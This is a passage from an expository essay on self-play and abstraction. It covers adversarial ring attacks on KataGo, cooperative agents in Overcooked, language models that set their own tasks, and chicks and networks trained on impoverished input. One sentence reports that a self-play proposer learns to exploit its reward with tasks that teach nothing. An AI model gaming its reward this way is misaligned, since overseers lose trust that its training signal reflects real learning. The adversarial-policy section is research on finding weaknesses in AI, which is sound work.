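Finally, what the agent learns in the states it visits has to apply to those it doesn't. A small set of rules doesn't guarantee this. A few lines of code can define a pseudorandom number generator whose outputs look unrelated, and a learner that studied billions of them would probably be no better at predicting the next. Chess is different because the same patterns, such as a trapped piece or an exposed king, recur in countless positions. The learner also needs a bias that suits those patterns. AlphaZero's network applies the same small filters all over the board, so it can easily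 recognise a local pattern wherever it occurs. Silver and colleagues thought this design suited Go better than chess, where pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. It worked for chess anyway, so the bias evidently doesn't have to match the environment perfectly.

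## What does self-play leave unlearned?

An agent that trains against itself meets only the situations that it and its copies create. Even millions of practice games may not prepare it for others. Researchers have looked for such gaps in Go programs facing opponents unlike themselves, in agents playing cooperative games with unfamiliar partners, and in language models that write their own exercises. In each setting, what the agent learned depended on its rules, its fellow players and the checks on its answers.

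### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, however well they play. Judging which groups are alive is a basic skill.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses that remained after self-play. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo in particular by playing against a frozen copy of it. The adversary's training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

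An earlier adversary had found a loophole in how games end, which the researchers closed with a hand-written rule. The new one exploited errors in how KataGo evaluated the board. It led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then captured it. The table gives its win rate against KataGo without the extra rule, as the researchers varied how many continuations KataGo's search simulated before each move.

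| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Search helped, but it did not make up for what the network had failed to learn. With ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost most of its games.

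Even amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Other people have used the strategy against several leading programs. The weakness therefore extends beyond one network or one exact sequence of moves.

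### What KataGo had learned about living groups

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture. The network evidently treated the ring as alive when it was not. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's developer suggested an explanation: the network judges whether a group is alive by a local procedure that fails on larger groups. A ring may be especially hard for such a procedure, because no single stretch of it shows that the whole group is surrounded.

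If this is right, KataGo had learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is alive. The shortcut worked for the groups that strong players usually form, which filled its training games, but not for living groups in general. A linear probe for "alive" might therefore be very accurate on ordinary positions and fail on ring-shaped groups.

Self-play can leave errors of this kind uncorrected when both copies of a network share them. If both evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so their games rarely contradict the evaluation. Tseng and colleagues likewise suggest that facing one opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Idealised versions of self-play, by contrast, provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and Wang and colleagues had expected self-play to find any easily discovered weakness.

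### Three attempts at a repair

Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training did not fully fix the weakness, which suggests that a lack of such positions was not the only cause. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries further, one won 65% of games against KataGo's network from December 2023, at 4,096 simulations per move. Another won 56% against the network from May 2024, even at 65,536 simulations. Both still used rings, though of slightly different shapes.

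Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo and its adversaries in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then they trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained against. Yet the last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

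All the adversaries in the arms race attacked rings. Their attacks differed in details such as the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly affect how hard the attack is for a person to stop. KataGo seems to have learned which particular rings were dangerous without learning what they had in common, even though the training data targeted that concept directly. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might still work, but it would be hard to produce, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

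The third repair changed the network's inductive bias. KataGo, like AlphaZero, uses a convolutional network, whose small filters may favour local rules. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had never faced a transformer, beat the program in 2.5% of games at a low search setting. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but they can't rule out a broader weakness of deep learning, because every program they tested used both.

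### When nobody looks for mistakes

An opponent in Go has an incentive to find errors, but in a cooperative game, two copies of an agent can settle on a convention that works for them, and neither gains by switching on its own. Self-play then stops producing new situations, even if other conventions would work equally well.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares, one above them and one below. A pair that trains together may learn that red goes up and blue goes down. If red is then paired with a different blue agent that has learned to go up, both head for the same square.

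The standard test for such failures is Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes a version in which they collect tomatoes, cook them in a pot, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both players get the same reward for each delivery, but they can block each other in a narrow corridor, or one can wait for help that the other doesn't give. Earlier studies that Jha and colleagues cite found that agents trained by self-play often coped badly with unfamiliar partners, including people.

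The usual remedy is to vary the partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, researchers train a population of agents by self-play and save copies from different stages of training. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. Its partners vary in skill and habits, but it usually trains in a single kitchen. In the grid game, such an agent might learn to go up if its partner goes down, and vice versa. If the green squares move, that rule may no longer help.

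### More partners or more kitchens?

Jha and colleagues did the reverse with cross-environment cooperation (CEC), which trains an agent only with a copy of itself but gives the pair a new layout in each episode. Their experiment therefore compares training with varied partners to training in varied layouts.

In the grid game, they placed the agents and green squares at random during training and held back the standard layout for testing. An agent that plays perfectly with a perfect partner needs three steps to reach its square, at a cost of 1 point each, and then earns 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps. Out of a possible 200 points, this gives

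(97 × 2 − 3) / 200 = 0.955

The CEC agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the held-out layout. They did better than the agents trained with varied partners, even though those agents had trained on that layout.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of five standard kitchens, scatters the pots, ingredients, plates and delivery points, and rotates the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They excluded the five standard kitchens from CEC's training and trained three competing methods, ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, separately on each one. E3T, the leading method for a single kitchen, adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains the agent to predict them. Every method trained for 3 billion steps.

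The researchers trained six agents with each method, starting from different random weights, and tested them in pairs that had not trained together. CEC agents had a higher average score across the five standard kitchens than agents trained with any of the three competing methods, even though only the competing agents had trained in those kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero every time.

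The zeros show how badly agents generalise from a single kitchen, but not that varied partners are useless in varied kitchens, because no group trained with both. The result in the standard kitchens is more informative, because the room was familiar to the competitors and only the partner was new. Agents might also score well because all six had learned the same convention, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. In a simulated population that gradually favoured the most successful methods, CEC and a fine-tuned version of it tended to take over.

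The fine-tuned version had trained for another 100 million steps in one of the standard kitchens. Its scores with new partners there rose substantially, but it did worse than the original CEC agents in the 100 new kitchens, so even brief training in a single kitchen undid some of the benefit of varied training.

### Working with people

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play with the agents, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. CEC agents, which had trained in varied kitchens, scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had practised with many partners in the same kitchen used for the test. CEC agents scored lower than agents trained by E3T, the best of the methods that specialised in the test kitchen.

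The players' opinions were more favourable. They rated CEC agents above the alternatives for adapting to what the player did, and found them the least frustrating. CEC agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that moving out of the way is a general norm useful in any kitchen, though an agent can lose points by following an inefficient partner's lead.

Training in different kitchens teaches an agent to deal with different people. One explanation is that a convention tied to a place, such as "put the onion on the third counter from the left", fails when the counters move, so the agent does better if it bases its choices on where the pot, the ingredients and its partner are now. Jha and colleagues argue that their agents learned this kind of task structure, while agents trained in one kitchen learned fixed sequences of movements. But they inferred this from behaviour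 and did not test whether the networks encoded a pot or a partner in the same way in every kitchen.

Another possibility is that changing the kitchen mainly improves coverage. A new partner leaves objects in odd places and stands where the agent's old partner never did, and an agent that has seen many arrangements is less likely to fail in these situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *OvercookedV2* by also training agents on states that an unfamiliar partner might cause. They concluded that poor coverage explains most of the failures with new partners in the original Overcooked. They then designed a new version in which even covering every state isn't enough. Some of its tasks require partners to work out a way of communicating as they play, and it is unclear whether training in more kitchens would teach that.

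### A model that writes its own exercises

Language models can use self-play to produce problems as well as opponents. One copy of the model proposes a task, another tries to solve it, and both learn from the result. This resembles Sukhbaatar and colleagues' Alice and Bob, but the tasks can be about anything the model can write down, so the scheme needs a way to check whether an answer is right.

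In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the programming language Python for this. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. In the last kind of task, the solver sees only half the examples, and its program has to work on the others too, which discourages it from just listing the answers.

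The proposer writes the programs and inputs, and the computer runs them to get the true outputs. It discards programs that crash, use certain unsafe functions or give different results when run twice. The solver then attempts each task several times. If its success rate is s, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
r = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that only returned its input.

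The rules of a game can provide the check instead. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker, and a simple negotiation game against itself. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its only reward came from the result of the game. Because going first can be an advantage, the method kept a separate average reward for each role. Without separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and wrote only its moves.

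Many problems have no interpreter or rulebook to check an answer against. For these, R-Zero, another system from 2025, has the model answer each question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. This works if the model's errors are scattered, because a single wrong answer then rarely outnumbers the right one. But if five of eight attempts make the same mistake, training rewards that mistake. KataGo had the same problem, because agreement between copies of a network can't reveal an error they share.

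*SPICE*, by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), takes its answers from documents. A Challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text. A Reasoner, which is the same model without the passage, then tries to answer it. The Challenger earns the most reward when the Reasoner succeeds half the time. The 20,000 documents cover mathematics and general subjects, so the questions can include facts the model doesn't already know.

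### How much did the models improve?

The table gives average scores before and after training. Each method used a different set of tests, so scores aren't comparable across methods.

| Method | Source of the check | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running code | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
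| SPIRAL | Game rules | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | Game rules | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| SPICE | Documents | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| SPICE | Documents | OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 20.5 | 32.4 |

The models' learning did carry over to other tasks. Absolute Zero trained its models only on code, but the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Other models trained on programming problems that people wrote or selected gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also report that their best 7-billion-parameter model beat comparable models trained on thousands of such problems. However, that model started from the version of Qwen that specialises in code. When Absolute Zero started from the ordinary version, it scored about 46.8, below the 48.6 of a model trained on 57,000 mathematics problems.

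SPIRAL's training included no mathematics tests, but it improved the models' scores on them. Training on poker alone raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, and adding the other two games raised it by only another 1.1 points. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7.

The choice of opponent also mattered. The model's training collapsed when its opponents moved at random. Against a fixed model from Google, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it found strategies that worked against that opponent. Its win rate stayed near 50% in self-play because its opponent kept improving too.

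It's less clear what transferred. SPIRAL used another language model to label the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions. Late in training, "case-by-case analysis" appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while "expected value calculation" appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Similar styles of reasoning therefore appeared in both, but these figures don't show that the network has one internal procedure for both.

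### Does progress stall without outside text?

The SPICE paper argues that self-play without an external source will eventually plateau or collapse. A model that learns from its own unchecked answers can compound its factual errors. If the proposer and solver have the same knowledge, the proposer struggles to challenge the solver and tends to write simpler, more repetitive questions. In the paper's experiments, SPICE outperformed R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four starting models, and removing its source documents reduced the improvement.

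This is reasonable evidence that outside text helps, but with that text SPICE no longer learns only from itself. The documents supply facts as well as checks, and knowing more facts helps on some of the tests. The case against closed loops is also weaker for code, because the interpreter can expose a wrong answer even if all copies of the model agree on it. With Absolute Zero, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps on tasks similar to those they trained on, although a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off. These runs were too short to show whether the larger models would have kept improving.

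Later work has examined why such training fails. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the filter that decides which proposed tasks enter training from the reward for solving them. When the researchers removed the filter, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever reward they used. They confirmed the result in an artificial language with 15 operations, which the model could not have known beforehand and whose answers were never ambiguous. Giving the proposer access to the true answers sped up the collapse if the solver learned from its own internal signal. An accurate check in one part of the process therefore isn't enough to prevent collapse.

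*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites another explanation for plateaus in long runs, that the proposer learns to exploit its reward. It can find tasks that earn a high score without teaching the solver anything useful. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default outcome when either the filter or the link to reality fails. It also describes Agent0, a successor to these systems in which one agent invents tasks and another learns to solve them with software tools. A reliable check is still necessary when the space of possible tasks is larger.

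### How much did the models already know?

The "zero data" claim in Absolute Zero applies only to the last stage of training. The Qwen and Llama models had already learned from enormous collections of text, including code and mathematics. Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random weights, they could read a Python program before self-play began. Self-play may have taught them new methods or made them more likely to use methods they already had.

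Several results support the second explanation. Absolute Zero improved code-specialised Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, so stronger models gained more. It improved Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2 points. Training Llama on mathematics problems chosen by people improved it by only 4.5 points, so being unsuited to self-play does not fully explain its small gain. SPIRAL also did little for an instruction-tuned Llama, but it added 8 points to the score of OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra training on mathematical text. The text a model had already been trained on seems to have strongly affected how much it could gain.

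SPIRAL's game results suggest the same thing. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of noughts and crosses and poker against a Google model than a player choosing moves at random did. Part of its later improvement may therefore have come from learning to follow instructions and format its moves correctly. Its average win rate across six games rose from 18.7% to 59.5%, but the standard instruction-tuned version of the model already won 57.6%.

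Still, random opponents also produced rewards, and training with them failed, so rewarding the model indiscriminately for what it already does can't explain all of the improvement. The task has to favour better reasoning over worse, even if the model learned the components of that reasoning from text. The strong results of Absolute Zero and SPIRAL are therefore evidence that self-play can improve a model that already has rich experience, but they can't show whether self-play could replace that experience.

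### Starting from random weights

A better test of that question removes the earlier training altogether. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. These programs output bytes, and the learner tries to predict each next byte. Neither transformer trains on text, images or any other natural data.

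The difficulty is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues give the generator a larger reward for sequences that would move the learner's weights in the same direction as its recent training did. A sequence that the learner has already mastered would hardly change the weights, and random noise would change them in unrelated directions. If the reward depended only on how hard a sequence was to predict, the generator could increase it by adding random bytes, which are impossible to predict and teach nothing.

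The generator soon found programs that produced recognisable patterns. By round 512, one was printing the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Programs drawn at random from the same language would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner, meanwhile, became better at predicting text, images, music and speech that it had never trained on. Its error fell along a curve of the form

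L = E + AC^(−α)

where L is the error, C is the computing power used, E is a floor that more computing can't lower, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. A learner trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly, although it drew on the same range of possible programs. As with Bob's tasks, the range of possibilities mattered less than which of them the learner practised.

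The learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples without any change to its weights, reversing strings and looking up items from a list with almost 100% accuracy. When adding numbers, it first copied digits from the examples, then got the lower half of each answer right, and after about eight examples began to get the upper half right too. This suggests that self-play alone had produced some methods that apply to new material, though the researchers tested for them only through the learner's predictions.

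These models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues used some text and DNA to choose training settings, though never to adjust the weights. A learner they trained on sequences from an artificial grammar did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images and sound. A designer who knows what structure to expect can therefore outdo self-play on data with that structure.

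Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that recur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, which is true only of a particular world. Self-play would not teach contingent information, even to much larger models. A learner might discover from its own programs that sequences often repeat earlier passages, but it could not discover the name of a city or the meaning of a word, because nothing in its programs depends on them.

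## Can a learner form abstractions from a poor environment?

Cowsik and colleagues' learner had no natural data, but it could practise on an endless supply of programs. If abstraction requires variety, learners with much less varied experience should fail to form abstractions. The most striking exceptions are newborn chicks, which can recognise the first object they ever see from new angles. Networks that learn from one child's surroundings may also be exceptions, as may networks that learn from fractals or strings of brackets before any natural data.

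### Chicks with one object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything the chicks see. Chicks also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test what chicks recognise without training them.

In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with a display at each end. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this object appeared on one display, either at the familiar range of angles or at one of 11 new ranges, while an unfamiliar object appeared on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. Chicks did well at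 both familiar and new angles. In one group of 11 chicks tested this way, every chick scored significantly above chance.

A chick could not have succeeded just by choosing the more familiar-looking image, because at many of the new angles the unfamiliar object matched the original view, pixel by pixel, better than the familiar object did. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, measured this in a harsher version of the experiment. A rule that compared pixels would have picked the right object at only 20% of the test angles, and a rule based on simple edge detectors at 28%.

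In that version, chicks saw only three images of the object, which switched abruptly once a second. They chose correctly in 59% of trials, significantly less often than chicks that had seen smooth motion over a wider range of angles. Six of the ten chicks performed above chance, or five if trials at familiar angles are excluded. All ten had imprinted on the object, so those that failed were attached to it but did not reliably recognise it from other angles. Three images were enough for some chicks, but more variety or smoother motion evidently helped.

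The type of experience also matters. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, raised chicks with line drawings that had no shading, colour or texture. After more than 100 hours with a drawing, the chicks were at chance overall at recognising objects, and only four of 12 did better than chance individually, although chicks that had imprinted on one of the two drawings were above chance on average. In a second experiment, the drawing turned through a full circle, which gave chicks six times as many views, but they still failed.

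Almost all these experiments come from one research group. In *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, Lemaire (2020) tried to reproduce a related report that chicks prefer slowly rotating objects. With objects similar to the original ones, the chicks strongly preferred fast rotation. This is a reason to want independent replications, though it doesn't overturn the main finding, because preferring an object isn't the same as recognising it.

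### Networks in the same chamber

Wood originally concluded that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning could explain the result instead. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual agent with a camera on its head walked from one random spot to another, looking at the object and turning its head. The researchers used the camera's images to train networks that started from random weights and received no labels. Like a chick, each network learned from only one object, seen through one 60-degree range.

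The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two objects at 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. When tested on the twelfth, the probes scored between 68.5% and 82.6% across networks trained by five different methods, where guessing would give 50%. Scores were lower but still well above chance when the probe was trained on one range and tested on the other 11. This is the mango test with angle in place of fruit, and the above-chance scores mean that the networks encoded the object's identity in a partly abstract way.

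The probe learned from labelled images of both objects, an advantage that no chick had. Pandey and colleagues therefore ran a test without labels, training a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object from a network's activity. The decoder then made larger errors on the unfamiliar object when it used activity from a convolutional network or from three of four transformers. These networks also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

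Some of the networks learned from the order of the images, a kind of clue that Locatello and colleagues' theorem leaves out. Their training pushes the code for each image towards the codes for the next two and away from all the others. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, give the loss as

loss = −log[(exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ)]

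where s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between an image's code and the next two codes, the sum covers every other image in the batch, and τ is 0.5. Suppose a batch contains the next two images and four unrelated ones. If all six are equally similar to the current image, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. If the next two have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0, it falls to about 0.24. An object usually stays the same from one moment to the next while its position and apparent size change, so this loss favours codes for what persists.

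A four-layer convolutional network trained this way improved from 52.5%, close to guessing, to 77.2%. Transformers also matched the chicks, although they have much less built-in knowledge of space. Pandey and colleagues therefore withdrew the claim that the chicks' behaviour requires innate features for recognising objects. They now argue that newborn brains have a general system for learning from sequences, and that this system is enough to explain the behaviour.

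This shows that a chick could learn the skill from what it sees, but it doesn't establish that chicks learn it that way. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that both chicks and networks may rely on distinctive parts of an object and have no representation of its whole shape. The networks also learned passively, whereas a chick decides where to go and what to look at. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) provides a benchmark for agents that explore the virtual chamber themselves.

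### Views from one object

An animal raised in a chamber with one object still sees many different images. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, if it learns from ten a second and sleeps half the time. At that rate, the 80,000 images in their largest training sets correspond to about four hours of a chick's life. For the best method, accuracy rose with the number of images until it levelled off at around 20,000. For another method it didn't rise at all, so extra views of an object don't help every learner.

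However, movement could not have shown the chicks any side of the object that the animation had not, because the object was a picture on a flat display. Walking around the chamber changed its apparent size, position and slant. To recognise the object from unseen sides, chicks and networks had to use features that stayed the same across a change in viewpoint they had seen only in part.

Some of the convolutional networks' success came from their architecture, which applies the same small filters everywhere, as AlphaZero's does. Untrained networks with random weights scored 60.1% with ten layers and 76.1% with 34 layers. The untrained 34-layer network beat an 18-layer network trained with the weakest learning method.

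Training then helped the smaller network more. With the best method, the ten-layer network gained 28.8 percentage points and reached 88.9%, while the 34-layer network gained only 4.2 and reached about 80%. The pattern held for the other methods and for different numbers of training images. Built-in structure and experience can therefore partly replace each other, but the network that was most accurate before training was not the most accurate after it. The best method also had a built-in bias, because it taught networks to ignore blur and shifts in colour, which its designers knew don't change an object's identity.

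Pandey and colleagues also compared training in the chamber with training on much richer video, recorded by head cameras that adults wore in everyday life. With equal numbers of images, seven of 11 models did better after training on the natural video, two did better after training in the chamber, and two showed no difference, though overall performance was similar. But the test used the two virtual objects inside the chamber. The chamber-trained models had trained there with one of the objects, while the models trained on natural video had no exposure to the chamber or either object, so the comparison probably understates what they gained from variety.

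### A bias that experience did not change

Learning from views cannot easily explain another of the chicks' abilities. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks in a virtual room where nothing ever hid the object. They then tested the chicks for object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when out of sight. Two virtual screens appeared, and the object moved behind one. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute near that screen than the other. In a harder test, a screen moved to the centre, covered the object and moved back with the object hidden behind it. Seven of the eight chicks searched at the correct screen.

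In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where the object always disappeared behind one screen and came out from behind the other. They saw this happen thousands of times, yet they still searched where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. A chick could pass this test by going to the place where it last saw the object, without any idea of a hidden object. That rule doesn't explain the results of the harder test, because there the object was last visible in the centre. Whatever rule the chicks used, their unusual upbringing did not change it.

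Wood, Ullman and colleagues conclude that chicks develop an inductive bias towards lasting, continuously moving objects before they hatch. One possible source is retinal waves, spontaneous bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. Like objects, the waves form connected patches that travel along continuous paths. Experience can still weaken the bias, since chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place did worse on tests of object permanence.

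### One child's surroundings

A child sees far more objects than these chicks, but mostly in the same few rooms and with the same few people. SAYCam contains about 500 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children. According to *Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories* (2021), 164 of those hours come from a child known as Child S.

In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained networks on this kind of video without labels. A linear readout could then identify common things in the child's surroundings, and needed only a handful of examples to recognise new members of a category. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used about 200 hours of video from a single child. On average, their best models reached about 70%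 of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Models trained to fill in hidden parts of an image could continue an object's rough outline and colour but struggled with finer detail.

The architectures had only very general biases, such as building large features out of small ones, and none specific to objects, faces or places. The order of events also helped here. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports that models trained on video learned more robust object representations than models trained on still images from the same recordings.

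In a 2024 study in *Science*, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video, paired with transcripts of what people were saying. When the network had to match a word to one of four pictures from the child's recordings, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, this fell to about 35%. The network had learned something general about what words refer to, but much of what it learned seems to have been tied to the child's home.

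These comparisons put the networks at a disadvantage because they see much less than a child does. 200 hours of video is only about 2% of the roughly 8,800 hours that a child awake for 12 hours a day spends awake in two years. The child also has a head start by the time recording begins, at around six months. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, published in 2026, found in brain scans that two-month-olds already represent different categories of image differently. Infants may learn these distinctions from two months of seeing, or some of them may depend on structure present at birth, so the result doesn't settle how much bias a child needs.

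### Fractals instead of photographs

Other researchers have removed natural images from the first stage of training. A fractal is a pattern with detail at every scale, and a short rule can produce one. For the Mandelbrot set, the computer starts with z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. If c is −1, z alternates between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 is in the set. If c is 1, z grows without limit, from 1 to 2, 5, 26 and so on, so 1 is not in the set.

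Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, generated images of fractals and labelled each one with the formula that produced it. A network first learned to identify the formula from the image, then trained on photographs. In some tests, but not all, it did better than networks first trained on large collections of labelled photographs.

*Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) applied the method to transformers. A transformer first trained on 10 million fractals did about as well as one first trained on 1.28 million unlabelled photographs, though it used almost eight times as many images.

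Some artificial images are more useful than others. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) notes that zooming in on the Mandelbrot set often produces areas with no features, so its generator chooses settings automatically and adds varied colours. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images from several random processes. The images did not need to look realistic, but they had to share some structural properties with real ones, and diversity was important.

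The first training stage lacked realism, but its 10 million patterns covered a wide variety of situations, and identifying which of thousands of formulas produced each pattern was a demanding task. These experiments therefore provide good evidence that a learner can acquire useful visual features without realistic images, but no evidence that it can do so without variety. The networks also trained on photographs afterwards, so their final scores don't show how abstract their representations were after training on fractals alone.

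### Automata and brackets

Language models offer a similar test. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight combinations, so a rule is a list of eight new values, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules quickly produce a uniform row, others produce repeating or random-looking patterns, and a few produce complicated structures that move and interact.

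In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), researchers trained separate language models on patterns generated by different rules, then tested them on reasoning problems and chess moves. Models trained on rules of intermediate complexity did best. Those trained on uniform or repeating patterns did worse, and so, often, did those trained on highly chaotic ones. A plausible explanation is that predicting a repeating pattern requires little more than copying, while a chaotic one has few larger structures to discover. A single short rule can give a learner useful practice, but only if the patterns it generates are neither too repetitive nor too chaotic.

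*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) compares artificial languages as initial training for models that then learn natural language. One consists of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as ( [ ] ). In another, every bracket has a partner but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. A third repeats a string, as in abcabc. Training first on either bracket language lowered a model's later error on natural text more than the same kind of initial training on natural text did. In that set-up, each bracket token could replace more than one token of natural language. Training first on repeated strings never lowered the error, even though predicting them also requires a long memory, so links between distant symbols were not enough on their own.

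Training on nested brackets helped most at around 1,000 steps, or about 65 million tokens, and the benefit shrank with further training. A short period of artificial training seems to act like an inductive bias by preparing the network to detect certain structures. If it lasts too long, the network may become too specialised in brackets.

The effect is also less reliable than a single set of results suggests. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested more artificial languages with natural languages from different families. The method sometimes reduced the amount of text a model needed, but the gains depended heavily on the training run and details of the set-up.

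### Poor in what?

Each of these environments lacked some kinds of richness but not others.

| Learner | Little or none | Still plentiful | Help from inductive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks with one object | Objects, scenery, sides of the object | Positions and distances, usually smooth motion | Expectations formed before hatching |
| Networks in the virtual chamber | The same | Thousands of different views | Image filters, or a preference for codes that change slowly |
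| Models of one child's video | Homes and people | Objects, natural detail, continuous motion | General assumptions about images |
| Networks that start with fractals | Realism | Patterns and categories | General assumptions about images |
| Models that start with automata or brackets | Rules and meaning | Different sequences from the same rule | The transformer's architecture |

The chicks are the best evidence against a strict need for variety, because they experienced little variety in objects, scenery or viewing angles. The chicks that succeeded after seeing three images come closest to showing clearly that variety isn't needed, though their own movement still varied what they saw. The virtual chamber's scenery hardly varied, but the chamber was a less poor environment for the networks than it looks, because the training loss added variety by making them distinguish thousands of views.

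### Could evolution have supplied the variety?

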